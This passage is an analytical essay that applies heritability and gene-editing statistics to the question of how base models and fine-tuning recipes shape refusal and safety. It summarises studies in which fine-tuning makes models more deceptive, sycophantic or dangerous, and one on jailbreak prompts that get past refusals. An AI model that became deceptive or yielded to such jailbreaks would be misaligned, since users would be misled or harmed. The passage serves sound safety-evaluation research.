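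Northcott's objection applies twice to model families, because both analysts and developers limit the variation. A sample of only one company's models may leave out variation in base models, and a sample of only Llama's descendants leaves out the difference between Llama and Qwen. Developers limit the variation when they choose recipes. If they all adopt one recipe because it works well, they turn an actual difference maker into a potential one, and H² rises to 1 although the recipe still affects every model.

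Bourrat (2019), in *Heritability, causal influence and locality*, makes the connection between actual difference making and heritability precise. He defines the range of causal influence of a cause as the variance in the effect that disappears once an intervention has set the cause's value. Heritability is then the actual range of influence of the genotype divided by the total variance of the trait:

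H² = (V(P) − V(P | Ĝ)) / V(P)

The hat on G means that an intervention sets the genotype. V(P | Ĝ) is the variance that remains, averaged over genotypes weighted by their frequency. In the second table this average is 24.7, which gives the H² of 0.503. The formula therefore agrees with the statistical estimate as long as genotype and environment are independent, even when their effects interact. However, it still averages over interventions that Lu and Bourrat would report separately.

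When a trait consists of categories instead of numbers, Bourrat measures uncertainty in bits. In an invented example, people with genotypes G1, G2 and G3 have the same distribution of skin-cancer risk, while G4 always leads to the highest of four risk levels. If a population contains only G1, G2 and G3 in equal numbers, genotype gives no information about risk and the heritability is zero. If all four genotypes are equally common, learning someone's genotype removes 0.81 of the 2 bits of uncertainty about their risk, so the heritability is 0.405. An analyst could apply the same method to base models if the trait were, for example, whether a model refuses a request, complies or asks for more information.

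The measure has two limits that affect how to read a high H². First, it combines how many different outcomes a cause can produce with how strongly each change in the cause affects a numerical trait. Second, it is relative. Bourrat points out that if the environment doesn't vary, any genetic variance gives a heritability of 1. Under a single recipe with no random scatter, two base models whose refusal rates differ by a tenth of a point would therefore have an H² of 1, just like A and B, which differ by 10 points.

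### How long a local figure stays useful

Lewontin objected in 1974 that the analysis of variance reflects the particular genotypes and environments in the sample, and concluded that it generally cannot serve as an analysis of causes. Bourrat considers this too harsh. He argues that a causal relation can be fragile because it holds only for some values of the cause or only under some background conditions. Either way, it is no less causal within its range, though a relation that holds more widely explains more.

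Bourrat also argues that Lewontin's standard would rule out many accepted causal claims in other sciences. Psychologists who repeated a set of published experiments got significant results in fewer than 40 per cent of them. One possible reason, besides poor methods and publication bias, is that the effects depend on background conditions that differ between laboratories. Bourrat proposes repeating the study elsewhere and describing the population along with the estimate, and he thinks heritability should be handled the same way.

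For a model family, this defence works well for questions about the past. Suppose an analyst finds that the base model accounted for 60 per cent of the variance in refusal among models released one spring, when developers used three recipes equally often. That finding stays true whatever developers do later. If its causal conditions held, it also explains why refusal rates differed among those models. A customer choosing among them can use it to decide whether the base model's name is a good guide to refusal.

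This defence is weaker for forecasts. The range of temperatures in a valley next year will probably resemble this year's, so a plant breeder can often use a local estimate for some time. The mixture of recipes can change as soon as a few large developers decide to change it. If they all adopted recipe 2 by the autumn, H² would be 1. If they learned that A was the laxer base model and compensated for it as in the population of twenty, H² would fall to 0.2. Developers could even make the second change in response to the analyst's own figure, a problem that a plant breeder doesn't have.

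An analyst can protect a forecast against some of these changes by publishing a table of refusal rates for every combination of base model and recipe. Lewontin made a similar recommendation for genetics, which Bourrat endorses. Geneticists call the line that shows a genotype's trait across environments its norm of reaction. With the table, anyone can recalculate H² for a new mixture of the same recipes, as in the population with 80 per cent recipe 2. They can also answer questions about single models, which Lu and Bourrat count as an advantage of their approach. A model made from B with recipe 2 refuses 20 per cent of harmful requests, and it would have refused 10 per cent if its developer had started from A. That comparison doesn't depend on what other developers did.

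The table can't cover a recipe that developers haven't yet tried. A table built from refusal-trained models, for example, would have had no column for OpenAI's safe completions. If effects had always added in the past, an analyst might guess that B would still refuse 10 points more than A under a new recipe, but the second table shows how wrong that guess could be. There, B refused 22 points more than A under recipe 1 and 10 points more under recipe 2. An analyst with only those figures could not have known that B would refuse 2 points less than A under recipe 3.

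## Measuring the effect of a deliberate genetic change

Breeders also want to know how much a trait will change before they replace one version of a gene with another. They can't predict this from a variance share, so they need a
different quantity, the average effect of a gene substitution, which Fisher introduced in 1930. The substitution was a thought experiment then, but breeders can now carry it out with genome editing.

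### Two readings of the average effect

Suppose a gene has two versions, or alleles, A₁ and A₂, and each individual carries zero, one or two copies of A₂. In the statistical reading, the average effect is the slope of the line that best predicts the trait from the number of A₂ copies. In the causal reading, it is the average change in the trait when someone replaces an A₁ with an A₂ just after fertilisation without changing the environment.

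Fisher described the average effect of an allele in both statistical and causal terms. In *The causal meaning of Fisher's average effect*, Lee and Chow (2013) argue that he intended the causal reading, since he had a separate term, the average excess, for the observed difference in a trait between groups that carry different alleles. They express the distinction in Pearl's notation, where E[Y | do(x)] is the expected trait value after an intervention has set x. For example, people who see mud can infer that it probably rained, but muddying the yard with a hose doesn't make it rain.

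The geneticist Douglas Falconer showed in 1985 that the two readings can give different numbers. Lee and Chow's example has 100 individuals. Replacing the first A₁ raises the trait by 3 units, and replacing the second lowers it by 2. If A₁A₁ individuals have a trait value of 0, the population looks like this:

| Genotype | Individuals | Copies of A₂ | Trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁A₁ | 40 | 0 | 0 |
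| A₁A₂ | 40 | 1 | 3 |
| A₂A₂ | 20 | 2 | 1 |

The covariance between the number of copies and the trait is 0.48, and the variance of the number of copies is 0.56. The slope is therefore 0.48/0.56 = 6/7, or about 0.86.

Falconer imagined picking A₁ copies at random and replacing them with A₂. Two thirds of the A₁ copies are in A₁A₁ individuals, where a replacement adds 3, and one third are in A₁A₂ individuals, where it subtracts 2. The average change is 4/3, well above the slope.

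Lee and Chow attribute the gap to a condition in Fisher's definition that the replacements must not change how alleles combine into genotypes. They measure this with the ratio λ = Q²/(PR), where P and R are the frequencies of A₁A₁ and A₂A₂, and Q is half the frequency of A₁A₂. Under random mating λ is 1. Here it is 0.2²/(0.4 × 0.2) = 0.5. Falconer's random replacements create too many A₁A₂ individuals, which raises λ. To keep λ constant, an experimenter has to make four replacements in A₁A₁ individuals for every three in A₁A₂ individuals. The average change is then (4 × 3 − 3 × 2)/7 = 6/7, which matches the slope.

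Gene–environment covariance also makes the two readings differ. If the individuals are plants and those with genotype A₂A₂ grow in richer soil that adds 2 units to their trait, the slope doubles to 12/7. Replacing an allele still changes the trait by 6/7 on average, because the edit doesn't move the plant. If the size of the effect also depends on the soil, Lee and Chow average it over all soils in the proportions found in the whole population and leave every edited plant where it is. An experimenter who moved edited plants into the soil typical of their new genotype could wrongly attribute an effect to a gene that has none in any soil.

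### Editing livestock

Editing tools such as CRISPR change DNA at a chosen place, and later generations inherit a change made in an embryo. Most editing work on livestock has concerned traits that depend on one gene, such as hornlessness in cattle. *Potential of promotion of alleles by genome editing to improve quantitative traits* (Jenko, Gorjanc and colleagues, 2015) simulated a trait that depends on 10,000 variants, most with tiny effects.

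In each generation they chose 25 males and 500 females as parents from 1,000 simulated animals. They then edited the variants with the largest effects in some or all of the chosen males, skipping any variant for which a male already had two favourable copies. After 20 generations, selection alone had raised the trait by 10.07 standard deviations of genetic merit. With 20 edits in each of the 25 males, the gain was 20.09. The table gives the gain as a multiple of the gain from selection alone.

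| Edits per generation | Spread over all 25 males | Concentrated on the best five |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1.31 | 1.96 |
| 250 | 1.56 | 2.83 |
| 500 | 2.00 | 4.12 |

Concentrating the edits in five males increased inbreeding, because their offspring were so much better than the rest that they supplied most of the next generation's breeding males. The average inbreeding coefficient reached 0.65, compared with 0.44 under selection alone and 0.45 when all 25 males received 20 edits each.

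Editing helped because it changes one allele at a time. A breeder using selection must accept or reject a whole animal, so a good allele can be lost because the alleles near it on the chromosome are bad. Under selection alone, the average frequency of the favourable alleles at the 20 most important variants levelled off below 0.8. With 20 edits per male, it passed 0.99 by the fifth generation.

The simulated breeders knew the effect of every variant exactly, the effects were additive, and no edit hit the wrong place. Chuang, Wellmann and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation of dual-purpose chicken breeding programs implementing gene editing*, call these assumptions very optimistic. In their own simulation, of chickens bred for both eggs and meat, breeders had to estimate the effects from 10,000 birds at first and 2,000 more in each generation. Many variants that improved one trait harmed another,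 and each edit had a 1 per cent chance of damaging the bird's health.

Under these conditions, editing sped up genetic gain by at most 81 per cent, and only for several generations. After 20 generations, the rate of improvement was the same with and without editing. By then, the variants left to edit had small effects, and the damage from stray edits outweighed their benefit. Chuang and colleagues recommend editing only while breeders can still find variants with reasonably large effects. Both results come from simulations, but the second is the better guide for breeders because they will never have a list of true effects.

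### Editing human embryos

In 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of two babies whose genomes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. His edits targeted a single trait, whereas common diseases involve thousands of variants. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) calculated what would happen if doctors could edit up to ten of the variants most strongly associated with each disease.

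For a measurable trait, their formula is short. Let pᵢ be the frequency of the trait-increasing allele of variant *i*, and βᵢ the effect of one copy. An average person has 2pᵢ such copies, so removing them all from *m* variants lowers the expected trait by

Σ 2pᵢβᵢ

For a disease, Visscher and colleagues assume that everyone has an unobserved liability, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that people whose liability exceeds a threshold *t* fall ill. Editing lowers the average liability by the same sum, and the share who fall ill becomes

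K_g = 1 − Φ(t + Σ 2pᵢβᵢ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The last column of the table is the fall in liability that the predicted risks imply.

| Disease | Lifetime risk assumed | Predicted risk after ten edits | Fall in liability (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | under 0.6% | about 0.9 |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% | about 0.8 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% | about 1.6 |
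| Major depression | 15% | 9% | about 0.3 |

Fairly modest shifts in liability greatly reduce risk because few people are in the far tail of the liability distribution. A single edit that changes the APOE gene from the ε4 to the ε2 version would lower the risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5 to 2.9 per cent. Five edits would lower LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations. Without editing, a couple would have to choose among tens of thousands of embryos to shift a trait by one standard deviation.

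These figures apply only to people with edited genomes. If 1 per cent of a population had the cholesterol edits, its average cholesterol would fall by 0.05 standard deviations. Visscher and colleagues also assume that the listed variants cause the diseases, that their effects add and that every edit succeeds. They accept that scientists can't yet make this many edits at once and are certain of few causal variants, and they think the technique may be about 30 years away.

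*Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), a comment in the same journal, replied that the technology carries considerable risk and uncertain benefits. Biopolitical Times' *Briefly Noted* objected that scores of countries and an international treaty prohibit the practice. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, oppose any use for at least ten years, citing a lack of medical need, unproven safety and unresolved ethical questions. The Hastings Center's *Off Target* notes that earlier attempts to use CRISPR in human embryos often caused chromosomal abnormalities and unintended changes.

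Visscher and colleagues agree that safety has to come first. They would start with single-gene disorders that kill early in life and move on to common diseases only much later. Their calculations follow from their assumptions, so the dispute over benefits depends on whether those assumptions hold.

### The forecast for an edited offspring

The livestock and human studies use the same method. The expected trait of an edited offspring is the trait it would have had without the edits, plus the sum of the edits' effects:

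expected trait = expected trait without edits + Σ Δxᵢαᵢ

Here Δxᵢ is the change in the number of copies of an allele at variant *i*, and αᵢ is the causal effect of one copy. If one edit adds two copies of an allele with an effect of 0.05 units per copy, and another adds one copy of a different allele with an effect of 0.1 units, the forecast rises by 0.2 units.

A breeder who predicts the unedited trait from the parents, as in the breeder's equation, needs h² for that first term. The gain from editing does not contain h², which matters only for how accurately the breeder can estimate the effects. In Chuang and colleagues' simulation, an estimate from N animals has an error variance of

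V_P / (2p(1 − p)N)

where p is the frequency of the allele. With 10,000 animals, a trait variance of 1 and an allele frequency of 0.5, the standard error is 0.014. At a frequency of 0.05 it is 0.032. Most variants associated with complex human traits have effects below about 0.01 on this scale, so a study of this size would miss nearly all of them.

If the environment becomes more variable, so that V_P doubles and h² falls from 0.4 to 0.2, each edit still changes the trait by the same amount. But the standard errors rise by 41 per cent, so the breeder needs twice as many animals to estimate the effect as precisely as before. In Jenko and colleagues' simulation, the breeders knew the effects, so h² did not affect the gains.

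When estimates are noisy, the estimated effects of edited variants also tend to be too high, because a breeder edits the variants with the largest estimates and some of those are large by luck. For a measurable trait, if the estimated effects are 10 per cent too high, the forecast gain is also 10 per cent too high.

The sum also covers only alleles whose effects someone has estimated. Gene-editing treatments for sickle cell disease alter a patient's own cells so that they make more fetal haemoglobin. These treatments target a transcription factor, a protein that controls other genes, and raise fetal haemoglobin far more than the common natural variant at the same place does, so a forecast based on that variant would have been much too low.

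### Markers that cause nothing

Offspring usually inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so a variant with no effect on a trait can be associated with high values of it because a causal variant is nearby. Breeders can select on such a marker because animals that carry it usually carry the causal variant too, but editing only the marker does not change the trait. Lee and Chow count a variant as causal if setting the genotype by experiment would change the expected trait.

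If some of the edited variants don't affect a measurable trait, the loss is proportional to the share of the effect they were supposed to supply. For a disease, the loss can be larger. Visscher and colleagues predicted that ten edits would cut the risk of coronary artery disease 32.2-fold, from 6 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. If the two top-ranked variants had no effect on the disease, the cut would be 9.5-fold, to about 0.6 per cent. A variant that doesn't affect the intended trait may also affect another one, in which case editing it brings a risk and no benefit.

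An association between a genetic variant and a trait can also come from the family or population people grow up in. Comparisons within families remove much of this effect. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* reports that heritability estimates from common variants are about the same within families as across them for most traits, but are often much lower within families for behavioural, cognitive and socioeconomic traits. For those traits, effects estimated across a whole population could badly overstate what an edit would do.

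### Effects that depend on the rest of the genome

An allele's average effect depends on the population in which it is measured. In the one-locus example, A₂ has an average effect of +6/7, so a breeder might give every individual two copies. The average number of A₂ copies would rise from 0.8 to 2, and the additive forecast is a gain of 1.2 × 6/7, or 1.03 units. But every individual would then have a trait of 1, so the population's average would fall from 1.4 to 1. The forecast has the wrong sign because the second copy lowers the trait, and the average effect describes only a small change in allele frequency.

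This matters for the human projections because the largest rely on rare protective alleles. Under random mating, Lee and Chow's weights reduce to 1 − p for the first copy and p for the second, where p is the frequency of the allele that the edit adds. If that frequency is 1 per cent, the first copy's effect gets 99 per cent of the weight, and only one person in 10,000 has two copies. The forecast assumes that a second copy helps as much as the first, but Visscher and colleagues mention that rare variants with large effects may be harmful when a person has two copies.

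Interactions between genes raise the same problem. Visscher and colleagues reply that most genetic variation is additive in both human studies and selection experiments on animals, but that evidence comes from combinations of alleles that occur naturally. They estimate that one person in two billion carries all ten protective alleles against Alzheimer's disease, so nobody has been able to check whether the combined effect of the ten equals the sum of their separate effects.

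*Beyond the Edit*, a review of genome editing in cereals, describes an experiment on five related rice genes that encode part of RuBisCO, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide. Disabling one gene at a time made no measurable difference to yield or photosynthesis in the field, but disabling several together had effects. Adding up the results of the single edits would have predicted no effect from the combined edits. In bread wheat, which has three versions of most genes, editing one version often does nothing, while editing all three can disrupt development. Each multi-gene result in the review comes from a single variety of its crop, so breeders don't yet know how well the gains would transfer to other varieties.

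The environment can also change the effect of a genetic edit. Visscher and colleagues represent this by multiplying the summed effects by r_g, the genetic correlation between a trait in today's environment and in a future one. For type 2 diabetes, an r_g of 0.5 would leave edited people with a risk of about 2 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent. The same formula covers differences in genetic background. However, breeders and doctors can't measure r_g for a future environment.

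### Effects on other traits

A variant that affects one trait usually affects others, which geneticists call pleiotropy. In Chuang and colleagues' simulation, editing made the egg-laying line gain meat faster but lowered its egg production. A breeder can account for known side effects by adding up the effects on each trait separately and weighting the totals, as the simulated breeders did in a combined score for eggs, meat and health. Unknown side effects appear only after the edit. Disabling the gene *CEPR1* in barley produced the steeper roots researchers expected, but also severely reduced the plants' fertility.

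Visscher and colleagues expect the problem to grow with the size of the change. Alleles with large effects tend to be rare in human populations, which suggests that natural selection has been removing them. An embryo edited to change one trait by a very large amount might not survive, and they think it is very difficult to predict how a new combination of variants would affect development before birth.

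A deliberate genetic change can occasionally have useful side effects. Disabling the wheat gene *MLO* protects the plant against powdery mildew but usually stunts its growth. In one wheat line, researchers deleted 304,000 DNA letters around one copy of the gene, which happened to switch on a neighbouring gene that transports sugar. The plants resisted mildew and kept their normal yield in field trials. Adding up the known effects of losing *MLO* would have predicted a lower yield.

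## Crossing base models with fine-tuning recipes

A base model is a file, so AI developers can fine-tune as many identical copies as they like, each with a different recipe, and measure what happens to refusal. Such comparisons are harder in biology, where a barley breeder has to grow the edited plants to learn what disabling a gene does to fertility, and nobody can edit the same human embryo twice to compare the results.

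In a factorial experiment, or cross, the analyst fine-tunes every base model with every recipe and repeats each combination with several random seeds. This keeps the strict recipe from going mostly to the base models that seemed to need it. Geneticists rely on segregation for that protection. The repeats also show how much the trait varies when only the seed changes.

In his 1951 Bateson lecture, titled "Statistical Methods in Genetics" (Bodmer, 2010, *Connections between genetics and statistics*), Fisher said that the factorial method "derives its structure and its name, from the simultaneous inheritance of Mendelian factors" (quoted in Davey Smith, Holmes and colleagues, 2020, *Mendel's laws, Mendelian randomization and causal inference in observational data*). When a pea plant with two versions of each gene, one gene for seed colour and one for seed shape, fertilises itself, its offspring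 show every combination of colour and shape, so one set of plants reveals the effects of both genes.

Animal researchers separate the effects of genes and rearing in a similar way, by cross-fostering. They move newborn mice between litters, so that pups with one mother's genes grow up on another mother's milk and care. The method can't undo what happened in the womb. A developer who starts from a freshly pretrained model avoids this problem, but an instruction-tuned model already carries the effects of its makers' tuning.

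### Reading a two-by-two cross

Suppose an analyst fine-tunes base models A and B with a plain recipe and a strict one, using three seeds for each combination. The refusal rates, in per cent, are:

| Base model | Recipe | Three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | plain | 9, 12, 15 | 12 |
| A | strict | 48, 52, 56 | 52 |
| B | plain | 27, 29, 34 | 30 |
| B | strict | 46, 51, 53 | 50 |

The strict recipe raises refusal by 40 points on A and by 20 points on B. Its average effect is therefore 30 points, which corresponds to Fisher's average effect of a gene substitution. B refuses 18 points more than A under the plain recipe and 2 points less under the strict one, so the average effect of using B instead of A is 8 points. The interaction is the difference between the recipe's effects on A and B, 20 points.

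The variances between runs within the four combinations are 9, 16, 13 and 13. Their mean is 12.75, so the seed noise s is about 3.6 points. With n seeds per combination, each of the four averages has a variance of s²/n. The interaction is calculated by adding and subtracting all four averages, so its standard error is 2s/√n, or 4.1 points. The average effect of the recipe is half of a similar sum, so its standard error is s/√n, or 2.1 points. The 95 per cent intervals are 30 ± 4.8 points for the recipe, 8 ± 4.8 for the base model and 20 ± 9.5 for the interaction.

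All three effects are clearly different from zero, but the base model's 8-point average effect doesn't match its effect under either recipe. The rule for such cases is marginality, which Bailey (2017), in *Inference from Randomized (Factorial) Experiments*, traces to Fisher's idea of interaction. In practice, this means looking at the interaction first and reading an average effect on its own only if the interaction is small. The recipe's average effect also depends on how much weight each base model gets. The 30-point figure weights A and B equally, but if nine in ten released models started from A, the recipe would raise refusal by 38 points on average.

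The base model accounts for only 6 per cent of the variance here, against 81 for the recipe, 9 for the interaction and 5 for the seeds, yet it makes an 18-point difference under the plain recipe. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a more extreme case from 60,112 yes-or-no safety results. The interaction between the model and its scaffold (the software and prompts around it) accounted for only 0.5 per cent of the variance, but the scaffold changed the safety rate of DeepSeek's model on TruthfulQA by as much as 47.5 points. Shares of variance are small in such data partly because each result is a single verdict, so most of the variance comes from differences between questions and from chance.

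### Swapping the training data of OLMo and T5

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a cross to find out where language models get their cognitive biases. These are systematic errors of judgement that psychologists first described in people, such as preferring a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent death rate. They measured 32 biases, scoring each from −1 to 1 by the difference between a model's answers to a neutral prompt and to one designed to elicit the bias. In the test for anchoring, for example, the second prompt first asks whether the model would allocate more than 74 per cent of a budget.

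Itzhak and colleagues used two models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's makers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a curated set of conversations. T5's makers had used Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. The fine-tuned versions leaned in opposite directions on some biases. In one test of whether a model judges arguments by how believable they are, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. This difference could come from the pretrained models or from the instruction data. To separate the two, the researchers fine-tuned each pretrained model on each dataset, with three seeds per combination, a procedure they called cross-tuning.

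The bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Scores averaged over three seeds correlated at 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with those of the makers' own fine-tuned versions, so the experiment reproduced the original patterns only moderately well.

To compare whole patterns, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and tested which label grouped the points better. Their main measure was the silhouette score, which compares a model's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. It approaches 1 for tight, well-separated groups and is about 0 when models are no closer to their own group than to another. They repeated the analysis with the score for every test scenario instead of one per bias.

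| Models grouped by | Silhouette, one score per bias | Silhouette, one score per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Automatic grouping (k-means) | 0.104 | 0.052 |
| Random labels | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Grouping the models by pretrained model worked better than grouping them by instruction data at both levels, and as well as or better than the two groups an algorithm chose on its own. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B models that other developers had fully fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations.

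Even grouping models by pretrained parent, the better of the two groupings, separates them only weakly. Models with different parents were on average 12 per cent farther apart than models with the same parent, and models with different instruction data were 4 per cent farther apart. The experiment therefore shows which factor matters more, but leaves most of the variation between models unexplained. It also can't show how many points a base model or dataset adds to any one bias, or how strongly the two interact.

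Each test also compares just two pretrained models, and OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as training text, so an effect attributed to pretraining could come from any of these differences. The researchers trained with LoRA and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, which may have weakened the effect of the instruction data, although the community models suggest that LoRA alone did not produce the result. Neither Tulu-2 nor Flan was meant to change cognitive biases. A recipe that targets a trait, as refusal training does, could easily outweigh the base model's influence.

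### When two base models share a corpus

The variation attributed to the base model in a cross can have more than one source. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) separated two of them, the pretraining corpus and the particular pretraining run. They took small models (one billion parameters) from 25 corpora, with three pretraining runs per corpus, and gave every model the same safety training with two seeds. They tested the resulting 150 models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text designed to get past a model's refusals.

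The corpus accounted for 49 per cent of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32 per cent and the safety-training seed for 19 per cent. Which prompts they failed to refuse depended mostly on the pretraining run. Failure rates per prompt correlated at 0.984 between two copies of one base model safety-trained with different seeds, at 0.811 between base models from different runs on the same corpus, and at 0.779 between base models from different corpora. Repeating one pretraining run with its original seed gave a correlation of 0.844 with the original, only slightly higher than the 0.811 for a different seed, because small differences in how the hardware computes add up over a long run.

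A developer who repeats a pretraining run therefore doesn't get a clone, and one base model from a corpus poorly predicts how the others will behave. When Chang and colleagues compared pairs of corpora using one model from each, they ranked the failure rates in the wrong order in 23.4 per cent of cases, judged against the average of all six models from each corpus. Estimating a corpus's failure rate from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 points. Using three base models with one safety-training seed each reduced it to 1.99, whereas using three seeds on one base model would reduce it only to about 3.0, based on the variance shares above.

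The researchers mostly used one safety-training recipe, so their shares don't measure how much recipes matter. In a small cross of three base models with a second set of safety data, the advantage of sharing a base model barely changed (0.178 against 0.175).

Models also partly resemble their starting models after narrower fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compared models before and after training on narrow harmful data. On two large question sets, the question-by-question scores of 60 to 85 per cent of the fine-tuned models correlated significantly with those of their starting models.

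### Crosses on safety traits

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, crossed eight parent models with 13 fine-tuning datasets to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained on a control with the same prompts but good answers. The controls barely changed behaviour, so the shifts came from the bad answers rather than from fine-tuning on those topics.

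They measured eight behaviours, and the table shows three of them and the average over all eight. Each shift is the rise in bad answers as a fraction of the largest rise possible, so 1 would mean every answer became bad. All figures are averages over the 13 datasets, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

| Parent model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Dangerous content | Capability | Refusal |
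|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.643 | −6.7 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.275 | −1.7 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | 0.172 | +1.0 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | 0.083 | +1.3 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.105 | −5.9 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | 0.088 | +0.6 | −1.6 |
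| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.032 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

The parent model matters a great deal, but its effect depends on the trait. Gemma-4-31B hardly changed on most behaviours but became much more deceptive. The models already gave deceptive answers 46 to 70 per cent of the time before fine-tuning, so Gemma-4's shift of 0.425 is a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points. Ministral's answers may look worse partly because it became less competent, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much capability and shifted far less.

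The same written recipe can amount to a different treatment for different models, and Qwen3.8-27B is an example. Domingues and colleagues suggest that it resisted fine-tuning on every dataset because its unusual architecture let LoRA reach the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. If so, its row reflects how weak the treatment was, and full fine-tuning might give a different result.

Smaller crosses show strong interactions too. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* reports fine-tuning four instruction-tuned models on several harmless datasets, including school maths problems (GSM8k), science questions with worked reasoning (Science10k) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC). The table gives the percentage of answers to unsafe prompts that a judge model rated harmful, and the gain in maths accuracy, in percentage points, after fine-tuning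 on GSM8k.

| Parent model | Before | After GSM8k | After Science10k | After ARC | Gain in maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 22.5 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 15.1 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 32.4 |

The maths recipe reduced harmful answers by 3.7 points on average, but three of the four models became slightly more harmful. The average fell only because of Qwen-3-4B, which started far above the others. After maths training all four models were between 6.9 and 11.2 per cent, much as if the recipe had moved them towards a common rate. The ARC column is misleading because models trained on that dataset learned to answer with one letter. The Qwen models often did so on safety questions too, and the judge marked many of those letters as unsafe.

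The paper also tested SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts the weight changes after fine-tuning to preserve safety. On Science10k, the most accurate SafeLoRA versions gave fewer harmful answers than ordinary LoRA on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-3-4B (by 2.5 and 5.8 points) but more on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B (by 3.1 and 4.0). These differences nearly cancel when averaged over the four models, so the method appears to have almost no effect.

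Both experiments started from models that already had safety training, so the parent's effect mixes pretraining with the company's earlier recipe, just as fostering pups after birth leaves the effects of genes mixed with those of the womb. Both ran each combination with only one seed, so an analyst can't tell an interaction between base model and recipe from variation between seeds.

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) repeated its runs with three seeds. After the same plain fine-tuning on a sequence of tasks, attacks succeeded 75.3 per cent of the time on a Mistral model and 41.0 per cent on a Llama model, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 2.5 points. The 34-point gap is much larger than the variation between seeds. The gap is not all interaction between base model and recipe, because the models refused at different rates before the training, 0.72 for Mistral and 0.97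 for Llama.

### Choosing models, recipes and seeds

The choice of base models and recipes should depend on what the experiment is for. A company choosing between two base models needs only those two, with the recipes it might use. A researcher who wants to learn about base models in general needs many, preferably including several from each family. The analyst should also test every base model without fine-tuning to record its starting point, and check that each recipe trains each model properly before comparing results.

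It helps to cross the parts of the recipes too, so that an analyst can tell which part changed the trait. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a study of how misalignment spreads through training data, combines three subject areas, four tasks and two kinds of answer (aligned and misaligned) into 24 datasets, and uses them to fine-tune three parent models. Within each subject and task, the two datasets differ only in the answers.

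The number of seeds needed depends on the noise, which varies a good deal. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained one recipe with different seeds and found that results varied about twice as much as the usual sampling error suggests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a single recipe gave a Llama-1B model a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

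Changing the random seed can reverse a conclusion. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code, using two seeds for 11 of its 12 parent models. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the insecure version was 0.33 points less aligned with one seed and 0.37 points more aligned with the other. Across the 11 models, the differences between the two seeds' results imply a seed standard deviation of about 0.5 points. This is much smaller than the effect on DeepSeek-V3.1 (3.06 and 4.42 points) but larger than the average effect on five of the other models.

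Three seeds in a single combination give a very poor estimate of the noise, since the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. Pooling the four combinations of a two-by-two cross narrows the range to between 0.7 and 1.9 times, if the noise is similar in all of them. Interactions take more runs to estimate than average effects. If the standard deviation across seeds is 3.6 points, an analyst needs 13 seeds per combination to estimate the interaction in a two-by-two cross with a standard error of 2 points, but only four per combination to estimate the recipe's average effect with the same precision.

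A full cross of eight parent models and 13 recipes, with three seeds per combination, would take 312 training runs. *Fisher's Ideas and the Design of Field Experiments* (Piepho, 2026) describes how plant breeders estimate noise without repeating everything. To test 1,000 new plant lines at five sites, they sow every line once at each site, then sow 200 of the lines a second time, choosing a different 200 at each site. Domingues and colleagues ran 104 combinations. Repeating 26 of them, chosen at random, would have brought the total to 130 runs and shown whether the differences between combinations exceeded seed noise.

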